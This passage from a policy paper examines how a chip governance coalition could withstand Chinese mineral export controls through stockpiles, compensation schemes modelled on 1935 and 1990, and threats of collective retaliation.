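The two governments described the deal differently. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that China would issue general licences, which would mean the "de facto removal" of all controls it had imposed since 2023. Teer points out that China never publicly announced such a removal. Chinese officials reluctantly told the EU that the terms would also apply to Europe, but exports of key materials had not returned to their old levels by September 2026.

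On 9 November, a day before the pause on the October controls was due to end, China's commerce ministry extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving details. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the extension came during talks on a lasting trade deal, shortly before Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Shenzhen.

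On 24 November the ministry also extended its suspension of the ban on sales to the United States, to 27 January. China still bans sales to American military users. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the short extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, who called it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

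Both readings are plausible, but either way two months is far too short to build a refinery, and companies cannot be sure how much they will be able to buy afterwards. They also cannot easily stockpile during those two months. Teer argues in an earlier paper that China has limited stockpiling abroad by keeping exports low. Chinese licensing officials also ask for details of production sites, products and final users, so they might notice if a buyer suddenly ordered more than its factory needed. IEA members could buy oil from many sellers when they built their reserves, but the G7 would have to buy some minerals mainly from China, the country it was preparing to resist.

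### What the G7 agreed at Évian

The G7 leaders set one numerical target at Évian, for rare earths and permanent magnets. They aim to reduce dependence on any single supplier outside the group and its partners to under 60 per cent by 2030, and to 50 per cent as soon as possible. Ministers are to set a target for other critical minerals by the end of 2026.

This would be a considerable change, but 60 per cent is still very high. If a country bought that share of its rare earths from China and lost all of it, the shortfall would be more than eight times the 7 per cent that triggers an oil emergency. The declaration's phrase "our dependencies" also leaves unclear whether each member must meet the target. The group could meet it on average while one member remained far more exposed, and that member would be the obvious one to punish.

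The leaders promised to increase national stockpiling capacity "where appropriate" and to exchange information on how they buy, store and release minerals. A new mechanism would warn members of shortages "when necessary". The minerals platform will run emergency exercises and help members share information about their stocks. It belongs to the non-binding Critical Minerals Resilience and Production Alliance, whose terms, published as an annex, describe it as a technical support function "without decision-making authority" (G7, 2026). Senior representatives will supervise the platform and meet at least every three months.

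| | Oil agreement of 1974 | Évian plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Treaty | Non-binding |
| Minimum stock | 60 days of net imports, rising to 90 | None |
| Start of an emergency | Supply loss of 7% or 12%, or one member losing more than 7% | No fixed threshold |
| Cuts in consumption | 7% or 10% | None |
| Sharing between members | By formula | No duty to share |
| Default if members disagree | Measures go ahead unless a special majority stops them | Each government decides for itself |
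| Target for new supply | None of this kind | Under 60% from one outside supplier by 2030 |

The Évian plan is better in one respect, since it deals with the dependence itself. The leaders counted 195 new projects in 2026, with 64 billion euros of investment. Emergency exercises could also expose mistakes before they do much harm, such as stockpiling metal that no member can refine. But under this plan, an enforcing state could not demand any minerals from its allies.

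The G7 would have trouble copying the oil rules for minerals. The 90-day stockpiling duty for oil covers one commodity with a few main products, while a duty for minerals would need separate minimums for dozens of materials, each in several grades. Members would also have to agree on who counts as a user, because a country that imports finished magnets may record almost no consumption of dysprosium even though its car industry would stop without it.

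### Japanese and American stocks

For now, protection depends mostly on national programmes. The state-backed Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC) stores critical minerals, and the G7 leaders named it as a source of expertise for the other members. Even so, China's restrictions soon left Japanese manufacturers worried about supplies.

The Trump administration announced Project Vault in early 2026. In the Climate Leadership Council's *International Coordination of Critical Mineral Reserves* (2026), Holly Rooper and Dan Giamo describe it as a public-private stockpile meant to keep American companies supplied during a shock and to create demand for minerals from outside China. The EU, South Korea, Australia and India have also announced or started reserve programmes.

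A stock's total value is a poor guide to how much protection it gives, because a large holding of cobalt is no help to a firm that has run out of terbium. To compare JOGMEC's reserves with Project Vault's, an ally would need to know the tonnage and form of each material, how fast industry would use it and who could have it. According to Teer's earlier paper, American and Japanese stockpiling largely gives priority to domestic companies. A Dutch or South Korean government should therefore not include these reserves in its estimate of s unless it has an agreement to draw on them.

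### How long a stock lasts

Stock cover, in months, is the usable stock divided by the amount of supply lost each month. Suppose the members of a coalition use 1,000 tonnes of a mineral a month. A punished state stops exporting 700 tonnes a month to them, and other suppliers continue to deliver the remaining 300. If the members have 4,200 tonnes of usable stock, they have six months of cover (4,200 / 700).

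If the export ban lasts nine months, the members lose 6,300 tonnes and can replace 4,200, or two-thirds. If damage is simply proportional to the missing tonnes, s would be 0.67. Real damage would probably come in jumps, because a factory can often get by with slightly less material at first but must stop when it lacks an essential part.

Several common problems would make the stock less useful. The table takes each one separately and again assumes a nine-month ban.

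| Problem | Effect | Time before supply falls short | Share of lost supply replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 tonnes leave the stock each month | 6 months | 67% |
| Hoarding | Nervous buyers order an extra 350 tonnes a month | 4 months | At least 44% |
| Wrong grade | 1,400 tonnes are too impure to use | 4 months | 44% |
| Missing plants | Members can process only 400 tonnes a month | None | 57% |

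The extra 1,400 tonnes hoarded in private warehouses can still be used or sold by their owners, which is why 44 per cent is a minimum. But those owners may be the companies with the most cash, while others close. Governments can hoard too. If a member with a third of the stock kept it for its own industry, the other members would have less to share even though the total had not changed.

Purity matters most to industries such as chipmaking, where metal good enough for an alloy may be useless. If buyers hoarded and some of the stock was the wrong grade, they would draw 1,050 tonnes a month from a usable stock of only 2,800 tonnes, which would run out in less than three months.

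The shortage of plants is easier to overlook because it can make the stock look larger than the coalition needs. At 400 tonnes a month, the stock would last ten and a half months, but industry would be 300 tonnes short from the first month. A similar problem arose with diesel in 2026. One remedy is to store minerals in the form that factories use. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the United States should stock finished magnets and specialised alloys as well as bulk material. However, finished parts are harder to share, since a magnet made for one motor may not fit another.

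The members could also make the stock last longer by copying the demand cuts of 1974. If they reduced consumption by 10 per cent, they would need to draw only 600 tonnes a month from the stock, and it would last seven months.

### What members gain by pooling

A joint stockpile helps most when the punished state singles out one member of the coalition. Suppose the coalition has ten members of equal size, and each uses 100 tonnes of a mineral a month and stores 420. If one member loses 70 tonnes of supply a month, its own stock covers the loss for six months, while the whole pool would cover it for 60 months.

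Rooper and Giamo similarly argue for coordination because no single act of coercion can exhaust allies' capacity to respond when several of them hold reserves. That holds as long as the other members keep receiving supplies. If the punished state cuts off all ten members, as China did to most of its customers in April 2025, the pool lasts six months and is no better than ten separate stocks.

Even then, pooling would have some effect on the coercing state's decision, because it could no longer limit its lost sales to one member. It would have to stop selling to all ten and quarrel with all of them, including governments that might otherwise have stayed out. China could also forbid buyers to pass on Chinese material, as it has already done for the Japanese companies on its list. Members could reduce this risk by filling the pool, or at least the part they intended to share, with minerals from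 elsewhere.

### Is the time worth the cost?

A stockpile gives companies and governments time to adapt to the loss of a supplier. European carmakers took about three months to find a way around the loss of Nexperia's chips, so six months of stock might have kept production going. But no affordable reserve of rare earths would last long enough. Teer's earlier paper concludes that American, Japanese and European efforts are not on track to replace Chinese production within a decade.

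Time may still help because long export bans also hurt the exporter. It loses sales, and its customers look for other suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China's use of mineral restrictions has set off changes that could gradually reduce its leverage. A state that expects to win in four weeks may reconsider if it would have to wait nine months. For this reason, CSIS's *Deterrence Runs on Rare Earths* calls for a large American reserve, which would show that a cut in supply could not stop the United States from expanding arms production. A good stock might therefore lower q as well as raise s.

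There is no direct evidence of such deterrence, and a stockpile might fail to deter. A coercing state that knew the stockpile would last six months could plan to restrict supplies for eight. China has also preferred reducing supplies to ending them, which gives it income and information while the shortage continues. Teer thinks this gradual approach has kept China's customers from making an all-out effort to diversify. Governments facing it would have to decide every month whether the shortage was bad enough to use the stockpile.

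The costs depend partly on how governments buy. Suppose the mineral in the example costs 50,000 dollars a tonne. The budget would then need to cover 210 million dollars to fill the stock and, if storage and interest came to 6 per cent of its value a year, another 12.6 million annually to hold it.

Buying the stock could also raise prices for other buyers. To fill it in two years, the coalition would have to buy 175 tonnes a month on top of the 1,000 it already uses. If this raised the price by only 10 per cent, the coalition's industries would pay 60 million dollars more each year, or 120 million over the two years. Some of that money would go to new mines outside China and might help them survive. The rest would go to existing suppliers, perhaps including the state the stockpile is meant to protect against.

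Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a nine-month ban that would cost the coalition 600 million dollars without a stock. A stock that prevented two-thirds of this loss would save an average of 40 million a year. Over ten years it would save 400 million, against 246 million in holding costs and higher prices if the coalition could later sell the metal for what it paid. If a third of the stock were the wrong grade, the saving would fall to about 267 million and the scheme would barely break even. Choosing carefully what to store can therefore matter as much as the size of the budget.

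Actual programmes may cost much more than this. The Modern War Institute cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, a US congressional watchdog, that closing the gaps it describes would cost 18.5 billion dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that American taxpayers could lose a lot of money if public investments and loans in critical minerals fail.

Prices can also fall when governments sell. A large release might ruin a new refinery outside China just as it began production, and investors who feared this might never build it. Rooper and Giamo want reserves to support such producers through purchases and contracts when China pushes prices down. This aim is sensible but can conflict with emergency use, since a manager who buys metal to keep a mine open will be reluctant to sell it cheaply a year later. Clear release rules would help both miners and manufacturers,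 and the oil agreement had them from the start.

Competing national programmes make most of these costs worse. If six governments stockpile the same scarce metal at once, they bid up its price. Rooper and Giamo propose an international board that would set reserve targets and coordinate purchases. Even if members had no duty to share their reserves, the board could save them money by arranging who buys what and when.

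Reserves also need upkeep after the crisis that created them has passed. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that in October 2026, as IEA members hurried to release more oil, a federal watchdog warned that the US petroleum reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size. A coalition might go years without a finding of tampering, and its finance ministers would be tempted each year to postpone repairs or sell some of the stock.

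An enforcing state has one advantage over the oil importers of 1974, because it can usually choose when to impose a penalty. It could first check its stocks, swap metal of the wrong grade and reserve time at a refinery. But the accused state would probably know that inspectors had found something, and could start slowing its exports before the coalition was ready.

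## Compensating states that enforce sanctions: Italy 1935 and Iraq 1990

A stockpile can replace lost imports but not lost customers, so governments have also tried to share the losses from sanctions through trade and financial support. The Covenant of 1919, the founding treaty of the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, contained an early promise to do so. Article 16 obliged members to cut off trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. In its third paragraph, members agreed to support one another to minimise their losses from these sanctions, and to help each other resist "any special measures aimed at one of their number" by the offender.

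A country that enforces sanctions can be harmed by the sanctions themselves or by retaliation. If it stops selling timber to an aggressor, its sawmills lose a customer, and the aggressor may retaliate by cutting off its coal. In the rule for deciding whether to punish, the lost timber sales count towards A, the cost of imposing the penalty, and the lost coal counts towards L, the loss from retaliation. The Covenant covered both kinds of harm but set no amounts, deadlines or shares.

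### Trade instead of money in 1935

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. About a week later the League ruled by fifty votes to one that Italy had broken its Covenant, according to *League of Nations Sanctions*, part of an online history of Ethiopia. Albania, Austria and Hungary, which depended on Italy or sympathised with its government, abstained.

By 19 October a committee of members had adopted five proposals, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces. Under the first four, governments were to stop selling arms and lending to Italy, importing Italian goods, and exporting rubber, transport animals and certain metals to Italy. Proposal V was meant to carry out the promise of mutual support.

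Proposal V offered new customers instead of money. Members would try to replace Italian goods with similar ones from countries that had joined the sanctions. If one of those countries had lost sales in Italy, the others would be willing to negotiate about buying more of that country's goods.

Many trade treaties made this harder because they contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles a country to the best terms its partner gives anyone else. If Britain lowered its tariff on Yugoslav eggs to make up for Yugoslavia's lost sales to Italy, Denmark could claim the same tariff, and Yugoslav farmers would gain little. Under Proposal V, League members that had lost no egg sales themselves would not make that claim, but countries outside the League had made no such commitment.

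The proposal created no fund and no method for calculating losses. Members had to replace Italian goods only "within the limits of the requirements of their respective countries", and a country that had lost sales could expect negotiations but no particular result. The practical steps dealt only with trade lost because of the sanctions, although members had also promised in the Covenant to help one another against retaliation.

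Yugoslavia was one of the most exposed members because Italy was among its largest customers, especially for timber and livestock. It lost most of that market while the sanctions lasted. Britain eased access for some Yugoslav farm goods, but this made up for only part of the loss. Germany, whose withdrawal from the League took effect on 21 October, bought much of what Yugoslavia could no longer sell to Italy. The sanctions therefore made Yugoslavia more dependent on Germany, which was also an aggressive power.

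Some governments protected themselves by asking for exceptions. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Poland accepted the ban on Italian goods but reserved the right to take delivery of warships that Italy was building for it near Trieste. Proposal III, which contained the ban, made no exception for existing contracts. A compensation scheme might have given Poland less reason to ask for an exception, but extra sales of goods such as eggs would not easily have made up for losing the ships.

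The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936 because they had not stopped the conquest. Italian troops had entered Addis Ababa in May. The banned exports had never included oil, which Italy needed for its war. In a thesis on British policy, Smith writes that Britain led the League towards sanctions but rejected any measure likely to cause fighting between British and Italian forces in the Mediterranean.

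It is therefore hard to judge whether better compensation would have saved the sanctions. More money for Yugoslavia might have kept the coalition together for longer, but it would not have reduced Britain's fear of a naval war, which had weakened the sanctions before Italy had to retaliate.

### A right to consult

The UN Charter of 1945 gives states less protection than the Covenant did. Under Article 50, any state, including one outside the UN, has "the right to consult the Security Council with regard to a solution" if the Council's sanctions cause it special economic problems. But the Council does not have to find a solution, and nobody has to compensate the state.

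After Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq. Jordan and twenty other states sought help under Article 50 of the UN Charter. The Council's sanctions committee could study their requests and appeal to other governments for help, but it had no money of its own to give.

The money came mainly through the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which the United States set up in September 1990. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the US Treasury staffed and chaired the group, and any country that gave aid could join. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank attended as advisers. The group had no connection with the UN, and a month later the British government saw "no useful purpose" in creating one (Hansard, 1991).

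### Who would pay, and whom

A World Bank official reported in a memo of 4 September, held in the Bank's *Liaison files* (1990), that the US Treasury had tentatively estimated that Egypt, Jordan and Turkey would need 9.1 billion dollars, 2.8 billion of it by the end of 1990 and the rest in 1991. Officials called the three "frontline" countries because the crisis hit them hardest.

Other governments' estimates differed. According to a later memo in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1990), France estimated that the three countries needed 6.3 billion dollars over the two years, while the European Community expected a gap of 9 billion in their international payments. The United States estimated 4.1 billion for Turkey, 3 billion for Egypt and about 2 billion for Jordan.

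The donors also disagreed about how to organise the aid. The United States wanted a single fund. Japan proposed a separate group for each country, and most of the G7 wanted the World Bank to chair these groups. Britain and Germany thought donors should give grants, but Japan and Italy opposed making this a principle. The United States insisted on taking the chair because it thought a joint meeting under its leadership would raise the most military and economic aid.

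American officials also reported that Saudi Arabia was willing to help Egypt and Turkey but not Jordan. Jordan was politically closer to Iraq, which would explain the reluctance, but it was also very exposed to the embargo. MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991), from an American research group that studies the Middle East, reports that King Fahd did agree to contribute $3 to $4 billion to a US Treasury fund for countries like Turkey and Jordan.

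By January 1991 donors had pledged 13.4 billion dollars, including 8.8 billion from the Gulf states and 2 billion from Japan. About 10.5 billion of the total was for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. Other recipients included Bangladesh, Morocco, Pakistan and Syria.

The Gulf states' two-thirds share would be hard to copy because those states were rich and had more to fear from Iraq than almost anyone else. A chip governance coalition would need a member with similar wealth and motive, or it would have to divide the cost among governments that each had less reason to pay.

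### What the donors actually paid

The next table shows how pledges and payments grew, in billions of dollars. The November pledges are from Hansard (1990) and cover only the three frontline countries. The March payments are from the newsletter MEES's *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991), whose headline misprints billions as millions. The May figures are from testimony by Frank Conahan of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991). The GAO also published the February figures and the October figures, which are in its *Persian Gulf* (1991).

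| Date | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1990 | 10.4 | – | – |
| January 1991 | 13.4 | – | – |
| February 1991 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 46% |
| March 1991 | – | 8.3 | – |
| 10 May 1991 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 55% |
| October 1991 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 65% |

Three months after the invasion, the group's pledges already exceeded the American estimate of what the frontline countries needed. Donors paid more slowly, and in October 1991, eight months after the war ended, they still owed 5.6 billion dollars. By mid-November, allies had paid 94 per cent of the 54 billion dollars they had promised the United States itself, mostly for its military costs.

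Part of this difference may have arisen because some of the economic aid was for projects, which donors normally pay for as the work proceeds. But MERIP notes that Saudi Arabia was slow to pay its cash pledges. An enforcing state would therefore be unwise to count on spending pledged money in the same month.

Even the military pledges led to disputes. In January 1991 Japan pledged $9 billion, and American officials believed all of it was for the United States. Japan later announced the money was for the multinational forces as a whole. Conahan found no formal written agreement. A fall in the yen had meanwhile reduced the pledge's value in dollars. In July President Bush accepted Japan's position, and the United States also accepted a smaller sum from South Korea after a similar misunderstanding.

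### What counted as a loss

The embargo was only one cause of the harm. In a March 1991 note in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1991), World Bank and IMF staff listed disrupted trade, lost tourism, higher oil prices and lost remittances as causes. They added that some of the affected countries already had serious economic problems.

Returning workers alone were a large expense for Egypt. In September 1990, the World Bank very roughly estimated that food, housing and other help for a million Egyptians coming home would cost about 185 million dollars. They had left because of the invasion, and Egypt would have had to support many of them even if it had not joined the embargo.

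The Gulf aid therefore covered a mix of losses from sanctions, war and higher oil prices, with no separate category for deliberate Iraqi retaliation. The four arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Trade lost through sanctions | Deliberate retaliation | What a harmed state could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16(3) of the Covenant | Covered | Covered | Mutual support of no fixed amount |
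| Proposal V, 1935 | Covered through trade elsewhere | No specific measures | Negotiations |
| Article 50 of the UN Charter | Covered if it causes special problems | Open to argument | Consultation |
| Gulf group, 1990–1991 | Covered | No separate cover | Nothing, since donors chose whom to help |

The 1935 and 1990 cases are mainly evidence that allies will share the cost of imposing a penalty (A in the rule). They are weaker evidence about k, the share of retaliation losses that allies would repay. A chip governance coalition may need to cover both kinds of loss, because a member could lose chip sales from the penalty and a separate export market from retaliation.

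Political rewards make the Gulf case harder still to interpret. Egypt sent troops to the coalition, and the United States forgave about 7 billion dollars of its debt. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off another 6.6 billion, although MERIP observes that Egypt would never have repaid some of this. Nobody can say how much of Egypt's relief was compensation for the embargo and how much was a reward for joining the war.

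### Measuring the cost of sanctions on Russia

A coalition that promised to repay losses would need to know what would have happened without the penalty. The September 2026 paper by Rios and colleagues shows one way to estimate this for whole countries. It uses data from 129 countries for 2000 to 2024 and compares 42 states that imposed sanctions on Russia with 84 that did not. Ukraine is not among the 42 because the war itself damaged its economy so much.

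For each sanctioning state, the researchers used the years before 2014 to learn how its prices and output normally moved with the average in the comparison countries. They also took account of eight conditions, such as investment and oil revenue. They then used the comparison countries' later experience to predict how the state would have fared without joining the sanctions. The difference between the actual and predicted figures is the gap, and the estimated effect of the 2022 escalation is

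effect = average gap in 2022–2024 − average gap in 2019–2021

The subtraction matters because many states had already sanctioned Russia in 2014, and because the model may have been slightly wrong from the start. Prices in the sanctioning states were about 5 per cent below the prediction in 2019–2021 and about 2 per cent above it in 2022–2024. That change produces the paper's main result, a rise of roughly 7.5 per cent.

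To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the calculation for 500 false coalitions of countries that had never imposed sanctions. Only about 2 per cent of these produced a price effect as extreme as the real one. About 10 per cent produced an equally extreme effect on output per person, so that result is less convincing.

The output estimate also depends on the baseline. Compared with 2019–2021, output per person was about 2.5 per cent higher than expected, but compared with 2021 alone there was almost no change. Annual growth was 3.9 percentage points lower than the earlier gap implied. The 2.5 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that sanctions made people richer.

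### Harm that national totals hide

An average for 42 states can hide large differences between them, especially since the paper weights them equally regardless of size. Prices rose more than predicted in 41 of them, with the largest increases in Central and Eastern Europe. Output per person rose relative to the prediction in 28 states and fell in 14. The falls were mostly in Northern Europe, the Baltic states and parts of Central Europe, including Germany.

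National figures can hide harm within a country in the same way. Suppose sanctions cost a fishing region 2 billion euros in exports while a manufacturer elsewhere in the country gains 2 billion in new orders. National output does not change, but the fishing region may still need help. Government spending can also keep output stable by moving the cost from companies to taxpayers. A scheme that paid only when national output fell would not cover these losses.

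Rios and colleagues did not estimate losses for households or firms. They found that greater dependence on Russian fuel was associated with worse results, so they suggest using import figures to predict who will need help and to guide burden-sharing. But this part of the study left out Austria, Germany and Poland, because trade statistics did not reliably record their pipeline gas imports. A coalition that based compensation on exposure would have to fix such gaps before a crisis, since a state that could not prove its exposure might receive too little.

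### Paying before or after the loss

Paying early keeps firms in business but means relying on forecasts. MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) reported that Egypt, Jordan, Turkey and Tunisia had published loss estimates by late September, and that Egypt's and Jordan's were much higher than before. A year later the World Bank found that losses in 1990 had been substantially smaller than it had first projected, according to MEES's *Effects of Gulf Crisis not as Severe as First Expected* (1991). Donors who had paid the early estimates in full would probably have paid too much.

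A sensible compromise is to pay an advance and audit the losses later. Suppose a member expects retaliation to cost it 1 billion euros, and the coalition has agreed to cover 80 per cent of proven losses. The coalition pays 500 million immediately. If auditors later find a loss of 700 million, the member is due 560 million and receives another 60 million. If they find a loss of only 400 million, it is due 320 million and must return 180 million. The coalition could spread the repayment over several years, because demanding it all at once might cause a second crisis.

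### Grants or loans

The Gulf donors' totals added grants and cheap loans together, which makes the effort look more generous than it was. Japan, for example, announced 600 million dollars in loans to Turkey, Jordan and Egypt at 1 per cent interest over 30 years. If the borrowers would otherwise have paid 8 per cent, and repaid the principal in equal yearly instalments, their repayments with interest would be worth about 272 million dollars in 1990. Japan's gift would then be the remaining 328 million or so, slightly more than half the announced sum.

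Loans suit a temporary shortage of cash. If a carmaker has to stop production for two months but can sell the delayed cars later, a loan may be all it needs. Loans are a poor way to compensate for a permanently lost market, because the exporter must repay the money without the sales that would have earned it. A coalition that counts loans towards k should count only the part of each loan that amounts to a gift.

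Conditions also affect what aid is worth. World Bank officials worried in 1990 that emergency money would let governments postpone economic reforms, and the Bank's staff later wanted future aid to support such reforms. Such conditions may be reasonable for development aid, but if an enforcing state has to cut subsidies before it can recover a loss it suffered for its allies, it may prefer not to enforce the rule.

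### Formula or bargaining

Bargaining over compensation worked fairly well in 1990, when one powerful government was determined to raise the money and others had strong reasons to give it. But it made each recipient's aid depend on its popularity with donors, as Saudi Arabia's attitude to Jordan showed. A chip-producing state would have to decide whether to punish tampering before this bargaining began, so it could not rely much on being compensated.

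With a formula, the state could estimate its payment in advance. The formula might set each member's contribution by the size of its economy and each payment by the loss of specific imports or exports. However, the choice of formula affects who gains and by how much. When Chowdhry and colleagues revised their model, the payments needed to equalise the burden of the Iran sanctions fell by about four-fifths. Members would therefore have to agree in writing on the method, the data and the currency before they knew who would gain.

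They could also combine the two approaches. A formula would guarantee a minimum, and richer members could choose to add to it. Jordan would then have received something in 1990 even if Saudi Arabia had refused to contribute more.

### Proving the loss

Retaliation can be easier to measure than the general cost of sanctions, because when a state singles out one country, its exports to that country can be compared with its exports to others. If China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan had fallen by only 26 per cent, like its yttrium exports worldwide, Japan would have received about 656 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026 instead of 18. About 638 tonnes of the drop therefore look like the result of Chinese pressure. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the 26 per cent fall includes the collapse in sales to Japan.

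This method fails if the punished state cuts off everyone, and it measures only the quantity of missing goods. To estimate the financial loss, auditors would need to know which factories stopped, what substitutes cost and how much production the firms recovered later. They would also have to deduct help from any joint stockpile, or the coalition would pay for the same loss twice.

The standard of proof should depend on the kind of payment. Customs data might be enough for an advance, while the final payment could require company accounts. Auditors should also check whether the firm took reasonable precautions, to limit moral hazard, which is a problem in the EU's plans. If the coalition demanded full proof from the start, large companies with good lawyers would probably be paid first, and small suppliers might close while still preparing their claims.

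## Proposals for collective retaliation

Compensation repays a state after it has suffered retaliation. Several writers would rather have allies prevent retaliation by threatening joint counter-measures in advance. A threat that worked would lower q, the added chance of retaliation in the rule for deciding whether to punish, with little harm to anyone. But apart from the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, none of these plans has become law, so the case for them rests mostly on trade figures and theory.

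### Cha's collective resilience

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposes a plan he calls collective resilience. If China coerced any member of a group of states, all of them would restrict the exports that China relies heavily on them to supply. Cha argues in *Collective Resilience* (2023) that even a country that needs China more than China needs it may sell something that China would struggle to buy elsewhere.

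One country acting alone would achieve little, because China could find another supplier or pay more for a single product. Cha therefore wants members to make a promise like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all.

Cha presented trade data for the plan in testimony to Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* (2023). He used United Nations figures for 2022 to count the products for which China got more than a given share of its imports from 18 countries it had coerced.

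| Share of China's imports of the product | Number of products | Value (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | 412 | 46.7 |
| Over 80% | 279 | 30.9 |
| Over 90% | 169 | 12.8 |

For example, China bought more than 90 per cent of its imported silver powder, which it uses in solar panels, from Japan. It bought more than 80 per cent of its imported Kentucky bluegrass seed, which it uses on football pitches, from the United States.

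The 412 products made up less than 2 per cent of China's total imports of 2.7 trillion dollars, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Must Contain China with Export Controls*. However, a product's value is a poor guide to the harm a shortage can do, as European carmakers found when they ran out of Nexperia's cheap transistors.

Cha suggests starting with the G7 countries and Australia, since China would find it hard to coerce economies of that size one by one. They supply 395 of these high-dependence products, worth 37.2 billion dollars. The United States and Australia account for almost 60 per cent of the value, so the threat would be much weaker if either stayed out. The group leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all essential to making AI chips.

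Cha, Kim and Lim (2026), in *China's Weaponization of Trade*, keep the plan and add much more evidence of coercion. They collected over 600 cases from three decades, according to Georgetown University (2026). The cases cover companies and individuals as well as states.

That is about 20 cases a year, so a group that answered every one would be retaliating almost constantly. Members would have to agree how serious a case must be, and whether pressure on one company counts. In 2019, for example, China punished the Houston Rockets, an American basketball team, after a staff member tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong, and few governments would start a trade dispute over that.

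### Are the goods hard to replace?

Cha measures China's dependence as a share of its imports, which leaves out what China makes itself. If China produced 99 tonnes of a chemical and bought one more tonne from Japan, it would count as wholly dependent on Japan. Cha accepts that China could replace some of the goods with its own production, but expects this to be expensive.

*Growing asymmetry*, a paper by the German China research institute MERICS, uses a stricter test. Under this test, China depends on a supplier for a product only if it imports at least twice as much of the product as it exports, the supplier provides at least 30 per cent of those imports, and few countries sell the product. China depended on the United States for 116 products in 2000 and 57 in 2022. Over the same period, the number of products for which it depended on the EU fell from 235 to 120.

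Food and farm goods make up 90 per cent of the value of the remaining dependencies on the United States. About half of those on the EU involve advanced technology, including medicines, machinery and precision instruments. MERICS may undercount advanced products, because customs categories often combine them with simpler ones. The most advanced chips, for instance, share categories with basic ones.

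Leshner (2026), in *Economic Weapons of the West*, looked for products that NATO members and America's Pacific allies could withhold, and found none of strategic importance. The most valuable product on the final list was a tropical fruit. But Leshner had already excluded raw materials, chemicals, components and machines, on the grounds that withholding them would also hurt Western buyers of Chinese goods. The result shows only that finished consumer goods give the allies little leverage.

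Machines are a more promising choice. *Constricting the Means of Production*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan dominate the market for many kinds of precision equipment that China imports in bulk. Like the ban Tan imagines in the Nexperia dispute, a ban on new machines would work slowly, but allies could add pressure by also withholding spare parts and repairs.

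### Other forms of the threat

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary-general, propose a broader pact among democracies in their *Memo on an "Economic Article 5" to Counter Authoritarian Coercion*. A democracy under economic pressure from an autocracy could invoke the pact, and the others would respond with proportional countermeasures, offer credit, and help companies find other suppliers.

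The memo does not specify which counter-measures members would take or who would check that the pressure was coercion. The comparison with NATO also implies less certainty than it seems to, because Article 5 lets each ally decide what action it considers necessary.

Teer wants Europe to deter China from cutting off minerals while Europe develops other sources. Europe would threaten to restrict China's access to the European market and to chip technology. At the paper's launch, held by the EU Institute for Security Studies, Teer argued that China uses its mineral controls to strengthen its industrial dominance and extract concessions, as well as to retaliate. To deter China, the threatened harm would have to outweigh all these benefits. A chip governance coalition also could not threaten to withhold chip technology if it was already withholding it as a penalty.

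Shannon O'Neil proposes that the allies use their power as buyers instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Uses Exports as a Weapon. A Buyers' Club Could Blunt It* (2026), she points out that the United States makes only about a third of the world's purchases, so Chinese companies can sell elsewhere when it shuts them out. A buyers' club of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would account for more than half of global consumption. Adding five more countries, including India and Brazil, would raise the club's share of consumer spending above two-thirds.

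Governments have made some movement in this direction. On 30 September 2026 the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and about two dozen other countries agreed to investigate excess steel capacity. A smaller group then issued a statement on other goods, such as cars, batteries and solar panels. O'Neil says these voluntary agreements "lack teeth" and suggests that members could add binding enforcement.

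A buyers' club would mainly protect its members' industries from cheap Chinese goods, and this may conflict with deterrence. If members have already closed their markets, they cannot threaten to close them in response to coercion. They would do better to agree on tariffs that begin only if China coerces a member.

| Proposal | Who would act | Main threat | What starts the response |
|---|---|---|---|
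| Cha | G7 and Australia | Withhold goods China mainly buys from them | Coercion of any member |
| Daalder and Rasmussen | Democracies | Proportional counter-measures | The target invokes the pact |
| Teer | Europe | Restrict market access and chip technology | China's use of its mineral controls |
| Council on Foreign Relations | A club of large importers | Buy less from China | No specific trigger |

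### Can governments stop private exports?

Private companies own most of the goods that Cha wants to withhold, so each government would need legal power to stop the sales. Export controls usually cover military and dual-use goods, so they would not normally apply to grass seed or whisky, two products on which China depends heavily.

The United States already has broad powers over technology exports, but the CSIS paper says Congress may have to grant new ones. It also proposes that the Commerce Department publish draft rules and the State Department define in advance what would trigger retaliation, so that China could see what to expect.

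According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing hold'em*, member states control dual-use exports in the EU, and the law limits the use of these controls as a bargaining tool. The EU could use the Anti-Coercion Instrument instead. It could also sanction particular Chinese companies, but every member state would have to agree.

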